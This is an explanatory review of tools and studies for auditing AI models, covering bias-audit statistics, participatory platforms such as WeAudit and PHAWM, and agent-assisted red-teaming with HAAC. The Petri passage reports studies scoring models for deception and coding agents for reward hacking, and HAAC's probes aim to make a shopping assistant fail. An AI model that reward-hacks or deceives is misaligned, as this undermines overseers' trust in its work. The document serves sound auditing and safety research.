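Because a chatbot's replies vary, a small sample can miss a failure. If a model fails on a given request 2% of the time, someone who sends that request five times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). After 50 tries, the chance is still 36%. Auditors therefore need to collect and read many replies to the same request.

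In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues interviewed eight people who build or study systems that use language models, including two doctors, three start-up leaders and two artists who research how models treat queer identities. All eight read outputs by hand, because automatic scores had not helped them develop their applications. One founder printed a thousand outputs and read them all. Chat windows were slow, and pasting replies into a spreadsheet was laborious.

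Many audit tools already existed by then, but most served other purposes. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. They counted 184 tools for setting standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 for analysing performance. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 supported advocacy, and 2 helped auditors communicate their results. Interviewees often adapted existing tools or built their own. The survey covered mainly English-language tools from Western organisations, and it predates most of the tools in this section. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 follow-up covering more than 400 tools, describes the same gaps.

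### One template, two names

Auditomatic sends the probes itself. The user writes a prompt template with placeholders, supplies their values, and runs the variants across several models. According to Auditomatic's *Audit-O-Matic, a no-code web app for auditing Large Language Models*, requests go directly from the user's browser to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the app's makers never see the data. The user has to set up that connection, which normally means opening a developer account and paying for each request.

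The reference letters for nurses called Maria and Mark suit this method well. The template could be "Write a reference letter for {name}, a nurse who has worked on my ward for three years." Suppose an auditor collects 50 letters for each name and counts how many praise the nurse's clinical skill. The counts below are invented.

| Letters that praise clinical skill | Maria | Mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
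| First 5 letters for each name | 2 (40%) | 4 (80%) | 40 points |
| All 50 letters for each name | 22 (44%) | 35 (70%) | 26 points |

The gap looks larger after five letters each, but it means very little. Six of those ten letters praise clinical skill. If the auditor shuffled the ten letters and dealt them into two piles of five, chance alone would make the piles differ by two or more such letters, as they do here, 52% of the time.

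For the full set, a standard formula gives the answer without any shuffling:

Pooled share = (22 + 35) / 100 = 0.57

Standard error = √(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.099

z = (0.70 − 0.44) / 0.099 = 2.6

The pooled share is the best estimate of how often the model praises clinical skill if the name makes no difference. The standard error is the typical gap that chance would produce in that case, about 10 points here. The actual gap is 2.6 times as large, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred audits. The auditor can be fairly confident that the model treats the two names differently, but less confident about the size of the difference, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 45 points. Detecting a smaller gap would take far more letters, nearly 400 per name for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%.

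This result covers only two names, but the auditor probably wants to know about gender. "Maria" may also suggest a Hispanic background, and "Mark" may suggest an older man. A better audit would use many names for each gender and compare the averages for each name, because another 50 letters for Maria don't show how the model treats Susan. The auditor should also decide what to count before reading the letters, since someone who checks 20 qualities can expect about one to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The auditor can test any unexpected pattern on a new batch of letters. Hiding the names and pronouns while marking also helps, since an auditor who expects bias may judge Maria's letters differently.

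Auditomatic requires no programming, but users must still design the experiments themselves. Its makers call it "perfect for bias audits" but mention no user testing.

Small audits can still reveal patterns. The University of Pennsylvania's school of education tells teachers that classroom audits don't need huge datasets, because experts who repeated students' analyses at scale reached the same conclusions. Students also tried variables that experts don't usually consider, such as age in an audit of gender bias in AI-generated images. Small audits probably work best when the difference is large. Five letters might reveal that a model always praises Mark's skill and never Maria's, but they would be useless for detecting the 26-point gap above.

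### Putting the replies side by side

An auditor still has to read the 100 letters. Gero and colleagues designed an interface for reading tens to hundreds of replies. It shows each reply in full because a summary might hide a difference that the auditor didn't yet know to look for. The replies appear in a grid, so an auditor could put Maria's letters in one column and Mark's in the other. The auditor can also highlight phrases that recur across replies, or the five most distinctive words in each reply.

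The main innovation is positional diction clustering, which groups sentences that use similar words at a similar point in their replies. For two sentences X and Y, the program calculates:

Text similarity = (words of X found in Y + words of Y found in X) / total words in both

It multiplies this by 1.5, adds a score for how close the positions are, and treats the sentences as candidates for a group if the total is above 1.2. At least 70% of the sentences in a group must come from different replies.

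The sentences "Maria is a warm and caring nurse" and "Mark is a skilled and careful nurse" have seven words each and share four, so their text similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. If both sentences open their letters, their position score is 1, the total is 1.5 × 0.57 + 1 = 1.86, and the program groups them. If one opens its letter and the other closes its letter, their position score is 0, the total is 0.86, and the program keeps them apart. The reader can see each group in one colour across the grid or as a list. In the list, the program greys out any word that matches the word in the same place in the line above, so only "Mark", "skilled" and "careful" would stand out under Maria's sentence.

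Gero and colleagues tested the interface with 24 graduate students. Most had some experience with language models, but few had explored the differences between models. Each student used both the new interface and a plain list of replies in collapsible groups.

In one task, students chose the best of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Nine short emails are easy enough to read in any layout, and some students found the grid overwhelming. In a harder task, students had up to ten minutes to list the differences between 25 replies from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed more differences with the new interface, a result with less than a 1% probability of occurring by chance. They also worked longer, averaging 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8. Students who spent more time found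 more differences, so the extra time may explain part of the gain. Gero and colleagues suggest that the interface kept people engaged.

An important limitation for auditors is that the study counted the differences each student wrote down, whether or not they were true of the two models in general. An interface that makes patterns easy to see could also make accidental ones easy to see, and the students had no significance test to check whether a pattern was accidental.

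The team also ran eight case studies in which people brought their own tasks. Two participants together audited how models treat markers of identity. Another, working on feedback for journalists, found that her prompt failed once in 50 replies. She planned to build it into a web application that an incorrect output would break. (One failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%, so she would need more replies to know how serious the problem was.) Several participants hesitated to look at many replies until the facilitator suggested it. The participant with the least experience of language models, who was looking for possible confusion between trademarks, couldn't imagine reading more than 20 at once. The highlighting depends on repetition, and the program highlighted nothing in a set of stories and poems because they had so little.

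These studies are the closest any of the four approaches in this section has come to a test with non-expert auditors. However, results from graduate students with a facilitator available may not hold for members of the public working alone. Users must also choose which variables to put in the rows and columns, and a poor choice can hide an important comparison.

### Scoring agreement instead of reading

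*AuditLLM* (Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reduces how much the user has to read by measuring how similar a model's answers are. It assumes that a reliable model should give similar answers to differently worded versions of one question. The user types a question, and a separate language model writes five rephrasings. The user selects the most promising ones, and the target model answers them. The program turns the sentences of each answer into embeddings, measures how close they are, and highlights those that are at least 60% similar. A batch mode does the same for a spreadsheet of questions. The available models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, are now old.

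AuditLLM takes almost no skill to run, but interpreting its score does take skill. One of the team's sample questions is how many neurons the human brain has. If the model says 86 billion in one answer and 100 billion in another, the answers contradict each other but would probably score as similar because their wording is nearly identical. A short answer and a long one could both be right and score lower.

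Chance matters here too, as it did with the reference letters. Amirizaniani and colleagues acknowledge that the target model gives different answers even when the user repeats a question word for word. Low agreement among the answers to five rephrasings could therefore be random variation. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the original question several times and check whether the answers to the rephrasings agree less than the answers to the repeats. The tool's steps don't include this comparison.

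The batch results are even harder to interpret. The team plotted how similar each rephrasing was to the original question against how similar the model's reply was to a reference answer, and took a steeper line as a sign of consistency. But a model unaffected by wording would answer equally well however much the rephrasing differed from the original, so its line would be flat and an auditor following the team's rule would rate it as less consistent. Amirizaniani and colleagues recommend AuditLLM to "general users" but don't report testing it with them.

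Even a perfect measure of consistency would miss much of what an auditor is looking for. Suppose the auditor requests Maria's letter in five different ways and every letter praises her warmth, then does the same for Mark and every letter praises his skill. Both sets would score high. The bias lies in the difference between the two sets, which AuditLLM never compares. A consistency score can also miss factual errors, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it however the user words the question. Inconsistency can also be harmless, since there are many good ways to write a reference letter. The score is at best a hint about where to look, and Amirizaniani and colleagues present it as a starting point for further investigation.

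### LLM-FACETS: more checks, more numbers to interpret

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool with a wider set of measurements. The tool is designed for engineers and for people who can't program but must vouch for a model, such as doctors and compliance officers. It runs in a browser, but someone has to install it on a server first.

The check for factual grounding applies to systems that retrieve documents before answering. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) splits the answer into separate claims and looks for support for each in the retrieved text. The faithfulness score is the share of claims with support, so an answer with three supported claims out of five scores 0.6. Lucas and colleagues, who made the tool, reverse their own definition in an example, where they interpret a score of 0.6 as three of the five claims being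 unsupported. A compliance officer could make the same mistake. A high score also shows only that the answer matches the documents, which may be wrong.

To show confidence, the tool colours each token by the probability the model gave it, from dark green at 0.8 and above to red below 0.2. Low probabilities can point to likely fabrications, as Lucas and colleagues suggest, but they also appear wherever several words would do equally well. After "Maria is a", the model might split its probability among "dedicated", "caring" and "skilled" even though no fact is in doubt. The colours also don't show whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Checking that requires correct answers to compare against. Lucas and colleagues also warn that the same colour can mean different things for different models.

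The tool can also have several judge models score the same answer, and it reports how much their scores differ. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one unusual judge, but not of biases that all the judges share. For example, five judges that all give higher scores to answers praising a female nurse for her warmth would agree closely despite their shared bias.

Reproducibility is the best-supported feature of LLM-FACETS. Its standard text-comparison scores matched those of established software to within 0.00001, and the scores from judge models varied little over five runs. Users can export the scores, settings and judges' reasoning so others can check them. However, consistent scores don't show that the tool measures the right thing. It had no metrics for bias, fairness or toxicity when Lucas and colleagues described it, so it couldn't run the Maria and Mark comparison without an added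 component.

The user has to choose metrics that fit the question, decide what score is good enough, and work out what to do when two metrics disagree. The tool helps a little by warning users who choose only one metric for a property and by flagging pairs of metrics that correlate weakly. Lucas and colleagues illustrate this process with a hypothetical engineer, compliance officer and pharmacologist. They acknowledge that they have run no formal user studies with domain experts or compliance officers, and that it is an open question whether the tool enables independent oversight.

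*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools and found that most focus on usability and neglect whether the tools change how people develop AI. Auditomatic, AuditLLM and LLM-FACETS lack even a published usability test with their intended users.

### Tools for specialists

All four approaches leave a person to decide what to ask, whereas Petri, an open-source tool for researchers, gives most of that work to other models. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the users and software in it, the target model responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since passed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. This automation saves a great deal of labour, but *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater,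 Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found that the results depend heavily on the setup. The study tested coding agents for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks, and scored it from 1 to 10. When the auditor model was given transcripts of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Supplying only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same effect. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, and Slater and colleagues urge researchers to pilot their audits carefully. The same advice applies to someone using Auditomatic, since a differently worded template might widen or close the gap between Maria and Mark.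 Other specialist tools examine the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply. Researchers can train a small classifier to detect a concept in those numbers, or change the numbers and see how the reply changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mapped the existing interfaces for this work and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay users. As a speculative proposal, Huang and colleagues imagine a hiring manager checking whether a résumé screener relies on applicants' names and then editing the model to stop it.

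## WeAudit: ordinary users auditing together and reporting to developers

The tools described so far mostly leave auditors to work alone. With WeAudit, other people can see a finding, argue about it and check it before it reaches a practitioner. Its makers tested WeAudit on Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text, so the results apply only indirectly to language models.

Before building WeAudit, Deng and colleagues ran small formative studies with 11 users and 7 practitioners to learn what the tool needed to do. In interviews for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), practitioners had already described trouble recruiting and motivating suitable users, guiding them, and getting usable information from their reports. The formative studies led to six design goals for helping users notice and explain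 harms and giving practitioners findings they can act on.

The resulting workflow has six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Auditors can go back and forth between them.

### One audit from first prompt to verified report

Suppose Leila, who has no training in AI, is making a poster for a hospital open day. Her brother is a nurse. She asks an image generator for "a nurse at work" and gets four pictures of women.

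**Explore.** Four women may mean nothing on their own, so Leila needs a comparison. WeAudit shows the results of two prompts side by side. She enters "a doctor at work" as the second prompt and gets four men. Her vague unease is now a specific claim about how the generator treats two jobs. The prompt "a male nurse at work" would instead have tested whether the generator can draw a male nurse, like her brother, when asked.

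**Inspect.** Four images per prompt are too few, so Leila generates 20 for each. She counts women in all 20 nurse images and men in 19 of the 20 doctor images.

**Reflect.** WeAudit also shows Leila what other people have found, including a report that the generator gives cleaners darker skin than managers. She hadn't considered skin colour, and when she returns to her own images, she sees that nearly all the doctors are white. Auditors rarely test for things they don't already suspect. AdaTest++ left this problem largely unsolved, and seeing other people's findings helps with it. But if the first few reports are about gender, later auditors may all look for gender bias and miss how the generator draws people with disabilities. Leila can reduce this risk by noting her own impressions before reading anyone else's.

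**Report.** WeAudit gives Leila a structured form. With an empty text box, she might have written "sexist nurses", which would give a developer little to act on. To be useful, her answers need to include both prompts, the images, the counts, and who might be harmed and why. Mentioning that her brother is a nurse also helps, because a practitioner may want to know whether she has experience of the subject.

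**Discuss.** Another user objects that nine out of ten nurses in their country are women, so the generator's images are realistic. This is partly persuasive, because a generator that matched that workforce would draw 20 women in a row 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But if half the country's doctors are women, a generator that matched that workforce would draw 19 or more men out of 20 only about once in 50,000 tries. Leila's best evidence therefore concerns doctors, although she started with nurses. The users also disagree about whether a generator should copy the present workforce or show more variety than it contains, which more images can't settle. Deciding this means choosing a fairness criterion, as Leila did without noticing when she decided that four women were a problem.

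**Verify.** Finally, other people check the report. They can test whether the same prompts still produce the same pattern, and say whether they consider it harmful. A majority vote is reasonable for the first question but risky for the second. Suppose only 20% of people would recognise a certain stereotype as harmful, mostly because it concerns their own community. If five randomly chosen people check the report, there is about a 6% chance that at least three agree with it, and a 67% chance that at least one does. A practitioner who sees only the majority verdict would throw out nearly all such reports, which are the ones expert auditors are most likely to have missed. It would be better for practitioners to see who agreed, who disagreed, and why.

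### Three weeks with 45 students

Deng and colleagues had 45 students use WeAudit to audit Stable Diffusion over three weeks. The students filed 164 reports and wrote 62 comments. The team recruited 84 crowd workers to verify the reports, then interviewed 10 generative AI practitioners.

The students averaged 3.6 reports each in three weeks, a respectable number, but they posted only 62 comments on the 164 reports, so at least 102 reports received none. Leila's audit improved because somebody objected to it, and most of the students' reports can't have had that benefit. Verification by crowd workers partly makes up for this, since it doesn't depend on other auditors choosing to reply.

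According to Deng and colleagues, the workflow helped the students notice possible harms, reflect on them and describe them in ways that practitioners could act on. The interviews are good evidence that the format suits its intended users, but they only measured whether practitioners thought they could use the reports. The study did not examine whether any report led to a change in Stable Diffusion or another product. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how much each screen contributed, because a student who filed four reports might have filed three with a simple form and a good example.

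Practitioners should also be careful about using the number of reports to judge which faults are most common. If 30 reports concern gender and two concern disability, gender bias may be the more common problem, or the group may have included few disabled students. Adding more students with similar backgrounds would not fix this. Recruiting people from underrepresented groups might, but they would then have to do the work of explaining the harm.

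### From pictures to written answers

Much of the workflow would also work for a chatbot. A report on a reference letter needs the same information as a report on a picture, and people can discuss either. Deng and colleagues note that text outputs may need extra support. The paired comparison is the step most likely to need it, because reading text takes longer than looking at pictures. Leila can look over 40 pictures in under a minute, but 40 reference letters of 300 words each come to 12,000 words, or about 50 minutes of reading. Five verifiers would need more than four hours in total. It would help to line up similar sentences, as the interface built by Gero and colleagues does, and to ask verifiers to check a short marked passage instead of the whole letter.

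Results are also harder to reproduce with a chatbot. One prompt may be enough to show how an image generator draws doctors, but a chatbot's later replies depend on the earlier conversation. The report would have to include the whole conversation, which may contain private details that the auditor doesn't want to share on a public forum.

A larger difficulty is that text can be wrong and still read well. Some relevant evidence comes from search engines. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine the team had set up on a copy of Wikipedia. Participants searched for "famous doctor" twice, first with a program that matched keywords and then with a neural model that took account of meaning. They criticized the keyword results, which were poor. The neural results were much better, and participants instead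 criticized their lack of variety in gender, geography and profession.

For the last task, the researchers tampered with an irrelevant biography so that the neural model placed it among the top five results for a brand of painkiller. They showed only five results to make the odd one easier to spot. Participants accepted the list as genuine at first and became suspicious of the biography only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues call this "convincing wrongness".

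Their explanation is that participants trusted the neural model because it had done so much better than the keyword search. If they are right, comparisons can also mislead auditors, because a good system looks more reliable than it is when placed next to a bad one. The study can't confirm this, since it used only one altered list and every group saw that list after the earlier comparison. WeAudit's pairs carry less of this risk when they compare two prompts on one model, but they still can't reveal an error that appears on both sides, such as a chatbot inventing the same qualification in its letters for Maria and Mark.

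### The burden on auditors

The people best able to recognise a stereotype are often its targets, so they have to produce and study insulting material about themselves. They may then have to defend their report against strangers who see nothing wrong with it. Deng and colleagues discuss the invisible labour in this kind of auditing, which is effort that a company benefits from but doesn't count as work. If nobody acts on the report, the auditor has gone through this distress without any benefit to the community.

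*Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, an undated profile of the project from Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center, says that relying on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, risks exploiting unpaid labour. The WeAudit team is exploring payments for people without technical training, modelled on the "bug bounties" that companies such as Google and Meta offer for finding security flaws.

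Bounties may suit some auditors better than others. They pay only for problems found, so someone who tests carefully for three hours and finds that the model behaves well earns nothing, even though a practitioner would want to know that result. They also encourage people to file dramatic reports quickly, and if only the first report of a problem earns money, auditors have little reason to check each other's reports. An hourly rate avoids these problems but costs more. Rezk and colleagues paid each participant £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour workshop, or £16 an hour. At that rate, the verifiers' four hours with Maria's and Mark's letters would cost about £64 for a single report.

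Paying auditors doesn't give them any power over the result, either. Participants in the search workshops repeatedly asked for a way to correct or contest a ranking and to see how the system had produced it. One described filters on the results page as "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

### PHAWM: an audit that an organisation asks for

PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a British project, tries to address this by starting from an organisation that uses an AI system or is considering buying one. It began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding. The University of Glasgow leads it, working with six other universities and partners such as Public Health Scotland, the National Library of Scotland and Wikimedia. In February 2026 the project released its auditing workbench as free, open-source software.

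University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) sets out an audit in four stages. An organisation describes an AI system in plain language. It then invites people to take part, including decision subjects such as patients. Each participant identifies possible effects, good or bad, chooses metrics for them and decides whether the system passes or fails. The organisation then collects the results and draws up a plan of action. It can fix its own system or decline to buy someone else's, whereas WeAudit's users depend on developers to act on their reports. But the organisation also decides whom to invite and what to do with their answers, so it could ignore an unwelcome result.

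The method takes the form of a clickable diagram, which *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) described as still at an early stage. The steps auditors follow depend on whether the system predicts something or generates content, and on how much of its workings they can see. For example, they would check a risk score for bias and a chatbot for misinformation or offensive replies.

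Most of PHAWM's published evidence comes from workshops about prediction systems, where measurement was the hard part. In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) chose 12 people from 96 applicants, favouring marginalised groups, to consider SPARRA. Health workers in Scotland use this system to estimate a person's risk of emergency admission to hospital in the next year. Participants named harms fairly easily. The harm they ranked highest was that inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources could delay a diagnosis.

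The participants then tried to turn this harm into a metric. One proposal was that patients with little access should have the same average score as everyone else. This is demographic parity applied to average scores, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If the true risk is 30% for patients with little access and 20% for the rest, a system that gave everybody 20% would pass, even though it underestimated the risk of the patients the participants were worried about. Comparing predicted with actual admissions in each group would come closer to measuring the harm they had in mind. Participants wanted to identify the groups by income or employment status, but SPARRA's data include neither, so calculating the metric would have required collecting more information.

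The project's later paper, by Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues (2026), reports workshops on SPARRA and on a prototype that helps psychologists assess children's bonds with their caregivers. Participants identified effects that are missing from existing lists of AI harms, which supports the main argument for involving them. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that the 17 participants found the prospect of measuring those effects daunting, but responded well to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics. They felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail, and suggested a third option for effects that didn't fit either. The university's description of the released workbench mentions only pass and fail.

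These workshops helped shape the workbench, so they are not a test of the finished product. They also provide little evidence about written answers, which PHAWM has begun to work on with archivists and other heritage professionals. At a workshop in December 2024, described in *Generative AI for Cultural Heritage* (Bartliff, Kim and colleagues, 2026), these professionals rated their concerns about AI that writes catalogue descriptions and sketched an interface for auditing it. Catalogue descriptions may be a good place to start because an archivist can check each one against the object.

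### Where WeAudit stands

WeAudit remains a research platform. According to the Block Center profile, the team is working with eBay on tools to improve AI-generated product descriptions, with people guiding the quality control. This work moves the project from pictures to text and involves a company that can change the product when an auditor finds a fault. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which three eBay employees co-wrote, describes a later system, HAAC, in which AI agents support the human auditor at each step.

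## HAAC: what changes when AI agents help the auditor

In WeAudit, people think of the probes, spot the failures and write the reports. Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a system Park and colleagues published in September 2026, gives parts of this work to AI agents. Its agents are language models, each with instructions for one task. Park and colleagues tested HAAC on a shopping assistant, a chatbot that recommends products. Shopping advice is hard to audit because the same recommendation can suit one buyer and endanger another, and a false claim may lead straight to a purchase.

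Like AdaTest++, HAAC uses a model to write tests. AdaTest++ leaves every verdict to the auditor, while HAAC also offers a verdict and a written report. This saves the auditor effort, but makes it harder to tell whether the judgements in the report are the auditor's or HAAC's.

### Who does which task

HAAC builds on the workflow that Deng and colleagues designed for WeAudit. Park and colleagues divided an audit into six tasks and labeled each one automated, augmented or reserved. In an automated task, an agent does the work and nobody has to check each output. In an augmented task, an agent proposes something and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Only people do reserved tasks. The team drew on earlier research into user-led audits and met 15 times with three practitioners over four months. They say that other divisions are possible.

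| Task | Label | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose probes | Augmented | Scenario Generator suggests some | Auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Read replies and decide what to try next | Reserved | Nothing | Auditor does it all |
| Identify failures | Augmented | Detector flags possible failures | Auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Write the report | Augmented | Report Generator writes a draft | Auditor edits and submits it |
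| Combine reports | Automated | Synthesizer groups them | Nothing |
| Decide which findings matter | Reserved | Nothing | Practitioner does it all |

Suppose Leila, who audited the image generator, suspects that the shopping assistant makes claims it can't support. She describes a shopper and a product, say a student who needs a laptop charger, and picks the kind of failure to look for. The Scenario Generator returns three probes, each with a sentence on what it might expose. She ignores them and asks whether a certain cheap charger will power her laptop. The assistant replies that it definitely will, although it has no information about the charger's wattage.

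When Leila ends the conversation, the Detector processes the whole transcript. It returns a verdict, an explanation, where the problem occurred and a risk level from low to critical. It also has to choose one of eight failure types: safety, bias, hallucination (invented facts), privacy, manipulation, overconfidence, ignoring the shopper's limits, or abandoning the assistant's assigned role. Here it would probably choose overconfidence. The Report Generator then drafts three or four sentences from the transcript and the Detector's verdict, which Leila can edit before submitting the report.

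The Synthesizer groups finished reports by the probe's approach, failure type and product category. Practitioners see the groups on a dashboard, along with the probes that found nothing, so they can tell 10 failures in 12 attempts from 10 in 200. If Leila and the Detector disagreed, the dashboard shows both judgements.

Because the agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake can affect later steps. If the Detector wrongly flags a good answer, the draft report will repeat the error and the dashboard will count it unless Leila corrects it. The agents may also miss the same things as the assistant, since they and the assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. That model is now well behind the best.

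### Half the students found nothing

Park and colleagues tested HAAC in February 2026 with 71 students from one American university course. Most had never tried to make an AI system fail, but 46 were studying computer science, AI or software engineering, so the group was more technical than the general public. Each student audited the assistant for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with the first three agents, and the team varied which came first. This within-subjects design compares each student with themselves, which keeps differences in skill between students from distorting the result.

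A "success" in the table below is a probe that made the assistant fail.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probes sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successes | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Auditors with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Approaches tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories per auditor | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted per auditor | 2.4 | 2.6 |
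| Probes rated high or critical | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median report length | 16 words | 52 words |

The rise in the mean success rate is far too large to be due to chance, but it was uneven. Thirty auditors did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without them. Four people produced 15 of the 51 assisted successes.

Of the 71 students, 39 found nothing with the agents' help, but the sessions were too short to show that the agents are useless to half of all auditors. Most students sent only three to five probes with the agents' help. If each of the 310 probes had had the same 16.5% chance of success, about 34 students would still have found nothing.

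Coverage also widened, at least for individual auditors, who tried an average of 4.1 different combinations of product, approach and failure type with the agents, compared with 3.2 without. But they also sent an average of 0.9 more probes with the agents, and nearly every probe in both sessions was a new combination, so much of the wider coverage may come from working faster. The small rise in failure types could easily be due to chance.

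With or without agents, the 71 students collectively tried every approach and every failure type on the team's lists, so the agents did not widen the group's overall coverage. They did increase how many students tried each one. The median approach had 10 users without the agents and 21.5 with them. This is useful if an organisation has only a handful of auditors, but with 71 it mostly means more people looking in the same places.

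The lists also limited what anyone could discover. An AI classifier assigned every probe to one of the eight failure types, with no option for "something else". If a student had tested for a new kind of harm, the classifier would have labeled it as the closest existing type.

### How the study decided what counted as a success

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted probes (88.7%), but only 51 probes counted as successes, so at least 224 flags, about four in five, didn't match the recorded outcome. Some students complained that the Detector flagged harmless answers, while others said it caught safety problems they would have missed.

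The recorded outcome was the auditor's own verdict, and no independent expert checked it. Park and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, read each auditor's written reflection and final report and infer whether the auditor thought the assistant had failed. They instructed it to count ambiguous reflections as successes.

This arrangement has a weakness that affects only the assisted sessions, where the report attributed to the auditor was usually the Report Generator's draft. The Report Generator was instructed to include a sentence naming the type of failure, with no alternative for an answer that was fine, and GPT-5.2 was instructed to treat such a sentence as a sign of success. An unedited draft could therefore be counted as a human verdict even if the auditor had never judged the answer a failure. This can't have happened routinely, because 150 drafts were submitted unedited and only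 51 probes succeeded, but even 15 or 20 cases would account for a good part of the gain.

The auditors' ratings are also hard to reconcile with their verdicts. They rated 133 assisted probes high or critical, but at least 82 of those didn't succeed. The same mismatch appeared without agents, where 35 probes got such a rating and 11 succeeded. Perhaps the auditors rated how dangerous the subject was instead of how badly the assistant had answered. If so, the jump from 14% to 43% could mean that the Scenario Generator steered them towards more dangerous subjects, that the Detector's risk levels led them to give higher ratings, or both.

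Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why a change in the judging matters so much. They study success rates in red-teaming, and their formula separates the true failure rate from the errors of whoever does the judging:

Measured rate = (share of real failures recognised × true rate) + (share of good answers wrongly called failures × (1 − true rate))

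Suppose the assistant failed on 5% of probes in both sessions. Working alone, students recognised 70% of the failures and mistook 1% of the good answers for failures. When they could see the Detector's verdict, they recognised 90% of the failures and mistook 12.5% of the good answers for failures.

Without agents: 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.045

With agents: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.125 × 0.95 = 0.164

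These invented error rates reproduce the study's result almost exactly, even though they assume no improvement in the probes. An explanation more favorable to HAAC fits equally well. The assistant might have failed on 17% of probes in both sessions, with students overlooking three-quarters of the failures until the Detector pointed them out. HAAC would then have been a real help in noticing failures, but would not have improved the probes.

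Most of the gain in the assisted sessions doesn't seem to depend on sending the Scenario Generator's probes. In those sessions, 34 of the 178 suggested probes succeeded (19.1%), as did 17 of the 132 that students wrote themselves (12.9%), a difference that could be chance. But even the self-written probes succeeded about three times as often as probes from students working without any agents (4.4%). If all the assisted probes had done only as well as the self-written ones, the success rate would still have risen by 8 points, compared with the actual 12. Students may have learned from the Scenario Generator's examples, as several of them reported, or the Detector may have changed what they called a failure.

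The study can't separate these effects because the students used either all three agents or none. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the higher success rate may partly reflect how auditors interpreted the answers, and they suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved agents. One expert could review all 558 probes in a few days, and this would be more informative than another experiment of the same design.

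### Agreement and deference

In the study, the human auditors mostly made the same decisions as the agents, although the Block Center profile of the project describes them as "critical decision makers". On the 275 flagged probes, the auditor entered the same failure type as the Detector 264 times (96%) and the same severity 222 times (81%). Students left the Report Generator's draft unchanged in 150 of the 160 reports they submitted when a draft was available. One student admitted not spending much time thinking when working with the AI.

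Agreement this high could mean that the Detector was excellent or that students were just clicking through to the next screen. Students changed 53 severity ratings, so at least some of them weren't just clicking through. At least 213 of the 264 matches behind the 96% figure come from probes that the study recorded as unsuccessful, so a match doesn't mean the student agreed that a failure had occurred. In many cases, the student and the Detector chose the same label for a problem that, according to GPT-5.2, the student didn't think was there.

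Measuring deference requires knowing how often people would have agreed with the AI without seeing its answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, made that comparison with 410 people labelling themes in recorded community conversations. The majority labels of people working unaided included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% among other people who saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the screen presented them. The passages and GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the increase came from showing people the labels. People who saw the labels felt more confident but worked no faster.

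Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, as a company might. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its answers hadn't changed. A practitioner who took HAAC's 96% as proof of the Detector's accuracy would make the same mistake. The effect may be smaller in an audit, because choosing themes is more open to interpretation than deciding whether a charger fits a laptop. But judging whether a recommendation is biased or manipulative also requires interpretation.

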